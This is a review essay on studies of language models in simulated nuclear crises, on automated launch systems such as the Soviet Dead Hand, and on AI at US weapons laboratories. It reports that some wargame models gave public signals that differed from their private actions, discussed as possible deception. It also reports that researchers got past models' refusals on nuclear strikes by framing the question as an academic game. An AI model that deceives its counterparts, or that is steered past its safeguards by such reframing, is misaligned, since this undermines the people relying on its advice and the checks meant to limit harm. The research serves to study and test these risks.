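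Payne replies to this kind of objection that all three models had the same rules and briefings but behaved differently. GPT-5.2 kept losing its open-ended games when escalation might have saved it. So the rules did not dictate every choice, but it is unclear whether they made all three models more violent, because Payne never ran a version that rewarded peace.

Role-play raises a similar problem. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, and the models often repeated this description in their reasoning. Gemini's statements about using its unpredictable reputation as a tool may reflect the role as much as the model. But Payne points out that each model kept its style when it played the other leader.

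The same caution applies to his finding that nuclear threats rarely worked. After an action at the level of signalling or above, the rival stepped down 25 per cent of the time. After an action at 450 or above, it did so 18 per cent of the time by one count in the paper and 14 per cent by another. Real leaders who had just seen a nuclear explosion would fear for their cities and their lives, but the models had nothing at stake beyond the outcome of the game.

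The models also showed some restraint. In the scenario with a warning of an imminent enemy strike, Claude opened one game by returning its forces to their starting positions. It reasoned that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on a false report could cause the nuclear war it was trying to prevent. Petrov had similar doubts in 1983. Claude went on to win the game.

The blogger skyresearch criticizes the study in *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, objecting that Payne ran only 21 games, did not vary the wording of the prompts and had no human players for comparison. The blogger adds that a model told to produce both a public signal and a private action will naturally produce some that differ, so these mismatches are weak evidence of spontaneous deception. These objections are fair, but the post is less reliable on other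 matters. It says that the deadline effect rests on seven of GPT-5.2's games, when the paper reports twelve against other models. The blogger also speculates about the study's timing during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. He also says that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and that he built the game to study how they reason.

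### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Benjamin Jensen, who ran the CSIS game about Purple's AI, published a much larger test in August 2026 with colleagues at CSIS and the company Scale AI. They wrote 151 short scenarios: 76 on crisis escalation and 25 each on arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to seek nuclear weapons. They varied which country the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

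In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five courses: no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. No model recommended a nuclear attack in 2 per cent or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

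The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear course in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, although the researchers changed only the order of the options between runs. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear attacks most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

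When a model gives different answers to the same question, a leader can easily find support for a plan by asking repeatedly. If the model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a leader who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once.

The models' behaviour in crises also poorly predicted their answers on the other subjects. Gemini most often advised against escalating, but it refused to cooperate on arms control in 69 per cent of its answers. The format may partly explain those refusals, because models could only choose to cooperate or not. In a small sample where models could reject the listed options, they did so in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation every time.

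### Why the rates differ

Nuclear use looks nearly universal in Payne's games and very rare in the benchmark, partly because Payne's results are counted by game and the benchmark's by answer. If a player has a 2 per cent chance of choosing a nuclear attack at each decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one nuclear attack in a game with 31 decisions is 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent.

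The counting does not fully explain the difference in results between Payne's games and the benchmark. About 44 per cent of the choices in Payne's games that had a following turn were at the level of nuclear signalling or above, while nuclear threats and attacks together made up at most 23 per cent of any model's answers in the benchmark. Payne's lowest nuclear level is milder than a direct threat, which accounts for some of this gap. The rest probably comes from the design. Payne's models had a territorial score to protect, could lose and faced a rival that kept responding, whereas the benchmark's models gave one piece of advice that had no consequences.

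A third study rewarded nuclear use even more strongly. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest over resources. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and a launch always won. All three studies tested GPT-5.2, so its choices can be compared directly.

| Study | GPT-5.2's situation | Nuclear choices |
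|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation, with no score | Nuclear attack in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against a nuclear-armed rival | Tactical use or higher in 1 of 4 games against other models |
| Payne, deadline | The side with less territory at the end loses | Tactical use or higher in 8 of 8 |
| Touchent | One move, and a launch wins at once | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

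The same model can therefore appear peaceful or aggressive depending on the task. None of these percentages measures how often it would advise a real government to use nuclear weapons.

In Touchent's study, several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike. All nine answered when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Framing the question to get answers therefore removes the refusals that a real user might meet, although a determined user could disguise the question in the same way.

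### The language and the country

Touchent's main interest was language. The prompts gave the same rules and facts in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. They did not mention civilians or morality. Each model responded to each situation 30 times in each language.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch much less often in Japanese than in English, except when the country it advised was losing and only a launch could save it. When that country was already winning comfortably, the model recommended a launch in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two countries were level, the rate was 93 per cent in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. In the losing position, it was 97 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate in the winning position was 53 per cent in English and 13 per cent in Japanese. Five other models recommended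 a launch in most runs whatever the language.

To test whether the language of the prompt or of the reasoning mattered, Touchent told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. In the English runs without this instruction, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning included moral terms and in 11 of the other 17. The moral terms may have led to restraint, or the model may have produced both without one causing the other.

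Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons focus more on victims, which is plausible but untested. Claude translated the prompts, so differences in wording could also explain part of the effect, though the effect appeared in Gemini too. Switching languages does not always reduce launches. In the winning position, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in every French and Portuguese run, compared with 53 per cent of English runs. Two government staffs could therefore put the same crisis to the same model in different languages and get opposite advice.

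The models' advice also varied by country. In the benchmark, the eight models on average recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States, the lowest of the nine nuclear-armed states. Some of this variation may be sound, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and the models often reasoned from each state's own policy. In a small sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

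An analyst who used such a model to predict a rival's behaviour might think North Korea readier for nuclear war than it is. The benchmark cannot show whether the models are wrong about North Korea, because nobody knows the right answer. An earlier study, which Jensen also led and which was published in 2025, found that models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. It covered foreign policy more broadly and used older models, so the pattern evidently depends on the questions and the model.

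Extra sentences in the prompt had smaller effects. Adding that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five models.

### Whether to start a war

Most of these tests begin during a crisis, so they are more about escalation than the decision to attack. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested that decision by having a model play the leader of a nuclear-armed power and score invading another country from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that it would definitely invade. The five scenarios resembled cases such as Iraq in 2003, Ukraine in 2022 and a war over Taiwan. Chupilkin varied seven facts in every combination and ran each version 100 times on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

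| Change in the briefing | Average change in the score |
|---|---|
| Domestic support is 65% instead of 25% | +26 |
| Chance of quick victory is at least 70% instead of at most 30% | +23 |
| International condemnation is universal instead of limited | −9 |
| At least 10,000 of the attacker's soldiers die instead of at most 1,000 | −8 |
| Economic loss is at least 5% of GDP instead of at most 2% | −7 |
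| At least 10,000 civilians die in the invaded country instead of at most 5,000 | −6 |
| The window of opportunity is closing instead of stable | +1 |

The average score was 35. Similar models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly gave the same two factors the most weight, but their average scores ranged from 2 for the larger GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Fearon's bargaining model treats the cost of fighting and the chance of victory separately. In Chupilkin's experiment, a better chance of victory affected the model's choices about three times as much as lower casualties did. That ratio depends on how large Chupilkin made each change, and the models tested are now old.

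The briefing gave the models the chance of victory. A leader who overrates his army and tells a model that victory is 70 per cent likely will get advice that assumes the estimate is right. If the model could not question the estimate, its advice would reflect his overconfidence.

A closing window of opportunity barely mattered in Chupilkin's study, but Payne's models cited one in every game about a rising and a declining power. Payne focused his briefings for those games on the shift in power, and in some he told the rising side that the opportunity might not come again. In Chupilkin's briefings, the closing window was the last item in a list of seven.

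### Reducing escalation

Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can make the models less warlike with simple changes. They repeated the neutral version of the 2024 eight-country game with Mistral 7B, a small open model with little safety training that they expected to be hard to restrain. For each change, they ran ten simulations and compared the average escalation score with that of the unchanged game.

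| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature (randomness of the output) cut from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation added to the prompt | 8% |
| Model told to think about balancing its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 28% |
| Model told to think about ways to de-escalate | 57% |

Nuclear actions disappeared with the last change. They had already been rare, averaging 0.08 per country in each simulation, or about six across the ten runs.

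The results are encouraging for a government that wants restraint. An officer could add a short instruction at no cost and without technical training. But Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, and they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model that recommended giving in to every demand would have had an excellent score, even though that could be bad advice in a dispute with an aggressor.

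A lower temperature makes a model choose its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is restrained. It would also give a leader who asked the same question repeatedly fewer different answers to choose from.

Instructions can also easily make a model more likely to launch. Touchent's instruction to reason at length in English raised Claude Sonnet's launch rate in the winning position from 40 to 93 per cent, though it contained no argument for launching. A government could write instructions to get aggressive advice, or might get such advice by accident when it wanted caution. Military buyers would therefore need to test the whole system, including its standing instructions, its documents and the language its staff use, and repeat the tests after every update.

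### From simulated leaders to real ones

The largest gap in this research is the lack of human players. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues gave their scenarios only to models, so their results cannot show whether experienced officials would have been more careful. Lamparth's earlier study had 214 human players, according to skyresearch, but it compared them with models that developers have since replaced. Payne contrasts his models' readiness to use tactical weapons with the record since 1945, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon. This compares a game with reality, and human players in wargames have also been willing to strike at nuclear arsenals, as Schneider found in her game about a cyber weapon.

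Models also change quickly. Touchent's tests, run in March 2026, included Claude and Gemini versions newer than Payne's, and behaviour differed widely even within one family. When the two sides were level, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended a launch in the English runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 93 per cent of the time. Developers have since replaced all three of Payne's models with stronger ones. They may reason more carefully about a crisis, but greater ability does not guarantee restraint, and only new tests could show whether they behave differently.

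Armed forces already use such models. Payne told Axios, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but said that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) also reports that Elon Musk's company xAI has agreed to let the US military use Grok in classified systems. None of the studies described here tested Grok, the chatbot that President Trump reportedly questioned before the Venezuela raid.

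How far leaders would follow such advice and whether any would let a machine launch by itself are separate questions. To link the models' answers to aggression, researchers would have to give real planning staffs the same dispute with and without a model's help, starting early enough that the staffs could still choose whether to use force at all. They would also have to record every question the staffs asked the model, including any they repeated after an unwelcome answer.

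## Whether automated launch makes nuclear threats work for an aggressor

Most people who want AI in nuclear forces want it as an adviser. Letting it launch the weapons might give an aggressor a nuclear threat that other governments believe, though it also looks dangerous.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) gives two reasons why nuclear threats made for conquest are usually hard to believe. If the threatened country has a second-strike capability, carrying out the threat would bring ruinous retaliation. If it has no nuclear weapons, the aggressor would still break a strong norm against using them, and could expect sanctions, isolation and lasting hostility. The norm may help explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, although its opponent had none.

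Using statistics and case studies, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) that nuclear weapons help a state with anything beyond self-defence. They concluded that it is "exceedingly difficult to make coercive nuclear threats believable". Sceptics often cite the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan moved troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the change, but India fought instead.

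Even a believable threat may fail if it demands that a government give something up, because the government would have to back down in public and would be weaker in the next dispute. An aggressor can avoid part of this problem by seizing territory first and then threatening anyone who tries to take it back, as Pakistan tried to do at Kargil. Other states can comply with that kind of threat by doing nothing.

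The historical record may understate how well threats work, because when fear keeps a government out of a conflict, there is often no crisis for researchers to count. Schwartz and Horowitz think Russia's nuclear threats may have helped keep NATO from intervening more directly in Ukraine. At one point, American intelligence agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed.

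### A threat that leaves something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how a threat could work even if nobody would deliberately carry it out. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two mountaineers tied together. One cannot credibly threaten to jump, because both would die, but he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A state makes the same kind of threat when it raises the risk that a crisis will get out of control.

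Suppose country A has seized a province that is worth 20 to A and 10 to country B, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. B knows that A would not deliberately start such a war to keep the province. But if the confrontation carries a 1.5 per cent chance of accidental nuclear war, each side faces an expected loss of 15. That is more than the province is worth to B, so B gives way, but less than it is worth to A, so A stays.

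In this contest, the side that cares more can tolerate more risk. If the province is worth 30 to B, B will accept a risk of up to 3 per cent, and A will give way at 2 per cent. Sceptics have good reason to think the defender usually cares more, because people tend to be more determined to keep what they have than to gain something new. By Schelling's logic, brinkmanship helps an aggressor only when the defender's stake is small, as it may be for a distant ally of the country under attack.

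### Removing the choice

Governments can raise the risk of nuclear war by putting missiles on high alert, making public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon, or letting lower-ranking officers launch, as American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in some circumstances. A leader may also try to seem mad enough to launch. Barring a mechanical failure, though, someone still has to choose to fire, and the other side can hope that this person will refuse.

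Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automated launch could remove much of that hope. They compare a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it, because only the other can now prevent the crash. A leader who programmes a computer to launch if an enemy crosses a certain line, and switches it on, does something similar. They quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who writes that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

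In the example, automated launch would let A overcome B's greater stake. Even if B values the province at 30, it will give way if it believes there is more than a 3 per cent chance that the machine is on and will work. But A gains 20 if B gives way and loses 1,000 if B intervenes anyway, so the gamble is worthwhile only if A is at least 98 per cent sure that B will give way. A leader who keeps a way to switch the machine off can avoid that loss, but if B suspects that he can still turn it off, the threat is hardly more believable than before.

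### What the Soviet Dead Hand did

The usual example of such a machine is the Soviet Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, gave the first public account of it, and described a device that would launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top nuclear commanders were killed. His source, Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, later clarified that people in a protected command post would make the final decision, according to Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*

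Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, describes how the arrangement worked.

1. The early-warning system detected an attack, and the leadership could issue the preliminary command that opened the communications network.
2. Command centres waited for the launch order itself.
3. If they lost contact with the leadership and had confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, they could issue the order themselves.
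4. One way to send it was Perimeter, a set of missiles that carried radio equipment instead of warheads. They would fly across the country and transmit the order to the surviving forces.
5. Missiles in silos that received the order would launch without any action by their crews.

"Semi-automatic" describes Perimeter fairly well, because the system passed authority to officers in a bunker, who decided whether to launch, and the last step was automatic. American advocates of a similar system have written that Perimeter treats lost contact with the leadership as proof of an attack, but on Podvig's account, lost contact alone is not enough.

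Some Soviet officials wanted retaliation to be fully automatic. Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained in a memorandum that a proposal for this had received too little attention. Under the proposal, the leadership would have switched the system to automatic when war seemed imminent and officially told the adversary it had done so. The memorandum shows that the Soviet Union had not adopted the idea, and Podvig knows of no documentary evidence that the system ever ran in that mode.

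In September 2026 several news organisations reported that Russia had reactivated Dead Hand, after documents revealed a major upgrade of a command post inside a mountain in the Urals. Podvig replies that Russia had never switched it off. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on the upgrade, has written that Russia can now retaliate in either an "automated" mode, in which a human makes the final decision, or an "automatic" mode, in which no human does. Podvig says the automatic option already existed in the 1980s. He thinks the difference matters little in the bunker, because an officer who turns a key whenever a red light comes on adds little judgement. He worries more about automating the assessment of warning data and the issuing of the preliminary command, because an error there could start the whole process.

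Whether automated launch helps an aggressor depends more on what triggers the launch than on how automated it is. The Soviet Dead Hand system was meant to respond to nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. A government that wanted to keep a conquered province would need a system that launched in response to a conventional counterattack, and there is no public evidence that any state has built one. The Soviet Union also kept Dead Hand secret, so it could not have used the system to frighten anyone in a crisis.

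### Three experiments about Estonia

With no real cases to study, Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In it, President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect the missiles or aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

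Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, a measure of whether they believed the threat. They also rated their support for crossing it, a measure of whether the threat worked. The table shows how answers differed between the automated threat and the one Putin controlled.

| | 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
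|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant change (about 39% for both) |
| Support for crossing the line | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Belief that Russia would launch by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant change |

In the first study, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. The second study repeated the first without the sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. The effect on willingness to back down was then no longer statistically significant. This fits the idea that a threat is less effective when people suspect that its maker can still change his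 mind, but the support is weak, because an effect can fall below the significance threshold by chance, and the MPs did respond to the same shorter wording.

Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to make people back down by making the threat more believable. The MPs did back down more when a machine was in charge, yet they put the chance of nuclear use at 39 per cent in both versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates for a new technology with which nobody can bargain, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, MPs may have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for giving way to something unprecedented. The experiment tested neither explanation. MPs may also have expected a machine to be harder to stop after its first launch, which would make the same chance of nuclear use more frightening.

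The nine-point drop amounts to about ten people out of 117, and whether automation mattered more than explicit wording depends on the measure. In the 2025 version of the paper, each MP also rated a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. On the full seven-point scale, an explicit threat under Putin's control raised opposition by 0.39 points compared with the vague warning, and automation added another 0.18. When the answers are reduced to support or no support, automation accounts for about nine of the 13 points between the vague warning and the automated threat. In the same paper, explicit threats also made the public less willing to take any military action for Estonia, including kinds that Putin had not forbidden.

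Each MP read both the automated and the human-controlled version. This makes a small sample more informative, but it may let participants guess what the researchers are looking for. Schwartz and Horowitz randomised the order and cite research that found little sign of participants changing their answers to please researchers.

### From a survey to a crisis

In a real crisis, NATO governments would have no confirmation of an aggressor's claim that its automated launch system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that checking such a claim would be extremely hard. A government would not share the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation made threats more effective, governments would also have a reason to claim it falsely, and their rivals would know this.

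If people discount the claim in proportion to their doubts, a British public that saw a one-in-four chance that Putin was telling the truth would raise its estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 3 points, not 12. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat need not be fully believed, because a reasonable chance that the machine is real might be enough to make a government hesitate. They think such a claim would be most plausible from an autocrat who distrusts his own army or a leader who is losing a war.

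The MPs' estimates also cast doubt on how well the answers would predict behaviour in a crisis. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34 per cent after the vague warning and 39 per cent after either explicit threat. They at least partly believed all the threats, although threats of conquest are supposed to fail because nobody believes them. In the first study of the public, most people thought Russia would probably carry out an explicit threat, yet 42 to 47 per cent supported crossing the line. Perhaps they valued NATO's promise to Estonia enough to accept an enormous risk, or perhaps their survey estimates don't reflect the risks they would take in reality. Ministers in a real crisis would have advisers, allies and intelligence, and would decide together with other NATO governments, above all the United States, but the experiments included no Americans.

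The answers would discourage an aggressor, whatever explains them. In the numerical example, A needs to be 98 per cent sure that its rival will give way. Public support for an action is not the same as the chance that a government will take it, but no leader could be 98 per cent sure when the public is so evenly divided. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest".

Dead Hand has featured in at least one real exchange of threats, though no territory was at stake. In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, alluded to it in an online quarrel with President Trump. Trump then said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", according to *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (Axios, 2025). The Kremlin played down the move and urged restraint in nuclear rhetoric, according to *Russia warns against 'nuclear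 rhetoric' amid Trump row* (Shelton, 2025). *US nuclear signalling towards Russia* (Lavikainen, 2025) considered Trump's response useful for deterring Russian nuclear coercion, though it was unclear what the submarines had been ordered to do. The episode is a poor test of the theory because Medvedev made no demand and does not command Russia's nuclear forces, but it does show that the target of a threat can answer with one of its own.

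### Whether a leader would do it

The best-known advocates of automated launch are American, and they want it for deterrence. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that stealthy and hypersonic missiles could leave a president at most six minutes to decide. They proposed that AI detect an attack and choose among responses the president had already approved. O’Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that the idea should not be revived.

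Lowther and McGiffin gave more detail in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. After taking office, a president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In peacetime, their proposed system would only speed up warning and remind the president of his earlier choice. In a crisis, he could switch it to automatic and tell the adversary he had done so. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree before the system acted, and people would step in if they did not. Requiring agreement would protect against a flaw in one algorithm, but not against false data that misleads them all.

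They concede that presidents may refuse to choose responses in advance, but say nobody can know because no president has been asked to. As an alternative, their 2019 article described building forces that could absorb a first strike, so that a president would not have to decide in six minutes. They listed drawbacks, including the deaths of many Americans before any response and possibly the loss of the country's leaders. For a state that fears a disarming attack, such forces would still remove much of the reason to automate launch.

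Singer, in AI Frontiers, argues that no leader would let AI make the most important decision of his life, since politicians are usually confident in their own judgement. An elected leader who proposed automated launch could expect to lose office, as only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders guard their power even more closely, and in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. Singer also sees little military need for automated launch, because AI is useful for finding moving targets over weeks of conventional war, while planners usually choose nuclear targets in advance. None of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects concerned nuclear decisions.

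This argument is persuasive about letting a machine judge whether to start a nuclear war, but less so about a machine that carries out a decision the leader has already made. A leader who is very confident in his own judgement might like to fix his decision so that neither his generals nor his enemies could change it. Belyakov's memorandum shows that a senior official in a very centralised state took automatic retaliation seriously, though the leadership did not adopt it. Schwartz and Horowitz agree with Singer that most leaders are unlikely to take this step.

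Malfunctions give leaders another reason to refuse. Suppose the machine had a one in 1,000 chance each day of mistaking a routine patrol for an attack. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance of accidental nuclear war would be about 3 per cent, which is an expected loss of 30 for a province worth 20. The American false alarms of 1980 suggest that the real chance may be higher. Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of an accident might also push the target to back down, but the aggressor would run the same risk.

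These calculations change for a leader who has far more to lose. Suppose a ruler is losing a war he started and expects defeat to end his rule and perhaps his life, a loss he values at 500 on the same scale. The machine is then worth building if he thinks there is at least a 67 per cent chance that his enemies will stop, and a 3 per cent risk of accident no longer outweighs what he stands to gain. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the same danger, of a leader who turns to automation to "gamble for resurrection" when the conventional war is going badly. He might instead just claim to have such a machine, which would cost much less and carry no risk of a malfunction, but his enemies would have more reason to doubt him.

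## AI in building nuclear weapons and in preventing their spread

A leader who wants to automate a nuclear threat needs nuclear weapons first. AI may help states that already have them build new types faster, and may help other states acquire them. It also gives inspectors and intelligence services better ways to detect a secret weapons programme, and their findings can lead to negotiations or bombing.

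### AI at the weapons laboratories

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, builds and maintains American warheads. Most of the science happens at three laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so the laboratories use smaller experiments, the records of old tests, and computer simulation to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. They have long wanted the fastest machines available. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) recounts a 1943 contest at Los Alamos in which people with desk calculators kept up with punch-card machines for two days before tiring.

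In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer it was about to move to a classified network. OpenAI described the nuclear part of the work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. It promised that employees with security clearances would review selected uses. By August scientists from all three laboratories had access to OpenAI's o3 model on Venado, and the planned uses included studying how plutonium ages (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

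The government has since become more open about wanting new weapons from this work. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which is meant to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and data in one AI platform. Seven of its first 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* proposes using AI to turn eight decades of paper records into searchable data, plan experiments, draft safety documents, and speed up the handover from the laboratories that design weapons to the plants that make them. A later version adds a joint project with the Pentagon to cut the time it takes to develop nuclear and conventional weapon components from years to months. The department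 has not shown that it can meet these goals.

The first product was Aires Tide, an unarmed vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet in flight. Engineers entered the requirements, a commercial AI model produced thousands of options, and simulations narrowed them down. The engineers then refined the design with the model and made the final choice. In May 2026 the agency dropped the vehicle twice from 32,000 feet over Utah. According to NNSA (2026), it was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Brandon Williams, who heads the agency, estimated in War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, published in September, that each flight test would be perhaps ten times cheaper.

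Neither figure separates the contribution of AI from that of 3D printing, which the project also used. The result is also weak evidence about warheads. If a test vehicle fails, engineers can build another and drop it the next month. They cannot test a new warhead that way without a nuclear explosion, so they would have to rely on simulations based on old tests. Those simulations would be hardest to trust for a design far from anything tested.

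The weapons agency also depends more on private companies than it used to. It has been a leading buyer of supercomputers for 30 years, but Williams told a conference that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. The agency used its weapons budget to pay for a $10 million classified pilot project with Amazon, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*.

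### How rivals may read faster production

Williams wants the laboratories to develop "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" beyond those already planned, and to do so quickly enough to influence other countries' decisions. He says the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, not an arms race. In his view, rivals will gain little by introducing novel weapons if the United States can quickly field its own.

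This could make relations more stable. A government that trusts its factories can keep fewer warheads in reserve, and its rivals have less reason to hope for a lasting lead. But rivals would also see that the country could expand its arsenal at short notice, and might build more weapons first. A precise weapon with limited effects also makes a nuclear threat more believable, because a president might use it. That would help an aggressor as much as a state defending an ally.

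*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) ranks weapons research among the less risky uses of AI, far below advising a president in a crisis. This ranking makes sense if the danger is an accidental launch, since people have months to check a weapon design. But it leaves out how rivals respond to the resulting weapons.

Outsiders may also find the work harder to follow. Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group that monitors Livermore, calculates that about 89 per cent of the laboratory's requested budget for 2027 is for nuclear weapons activities, and infers that most of the laboratory's AI work is too. The group worries that decisions will increasingly depend on classified data and proprietary software that the public cannot examine. It also fears that AI-written safety reviews will miss hazards in old buildings.

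Other nuclear-armed states publish much less about their weapons laboratories. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that China's main nuclear weapons institute had bought American-made chips at least a dozen times since 2020, despite a US export ban dating from 1997. The purchases show that the institute wanted computing power, but not whether it used the chips for AI. The Energy Department justifies its own programme partly by citing its adversaries' "clear intent" to speed up their weapons development, but it gives no evidence that they are using AI to do so. If Russian and Chinese officials reason the same way about the far more visible American programme, each side will use the other's work to justify its own.

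### Knowledge, material and time

A state that wants its first nuclear weapon needs expert knowledge, nuclear material, an industry that can produce or process that material, and a way to keep the work hidden until it is too late for others to stop it. AI can supply some of the knowledge. Pruet and colleagues treat as an open question how far AI will lower the resources needed for chemical, biological and other threats, but they do not name nuclear weapons among those threats. Williams says that nobody can ask an AI system for a nuclear weapon and get anything useful. He has an interest in reassuring the public, but the history of nuclear programmes supports his claim. Libya bought equipment and weapon design documents from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and was still far from a weapon when it gave up its programme in 2003.

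Nuclear materials are also easier to monitor than AI models. Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model* ("Luck can run out. The atomic bomb is not a model"), a Romanian summary of a Foreign Affairs analysis, notes that governments can track and count nuclear materials, while anyone who has an AI model can copy it. Someone with a copied model would still need a factory to build a weapon.

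AI that made up for engineers' lack of experience might save more time for a country with no nuclear industry than for one with a large civil nuclear industry, but the second country would probably save a larger share of its time. In a hypothetical example, the first country would need twelve years to build a weapon, three of them because its engineers lack experience and nine to build facilities and obtain material. If AI cut the three years to one, the country would still need ten. The second country would need only two years, one of them because its engineers lack experience. If AI cut that year by the same proportion, to four months, the total would fall from 24 months to 16.

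The second case is more dangerous for peace because the country's neighbours would have eight fewer months to notice the programme, confront the government and negotiate. A rival that expects so little warning may want to attack before the programme begins. The country could also gain bargaining power without building anything, because others would know how quickly it could build a weapon.

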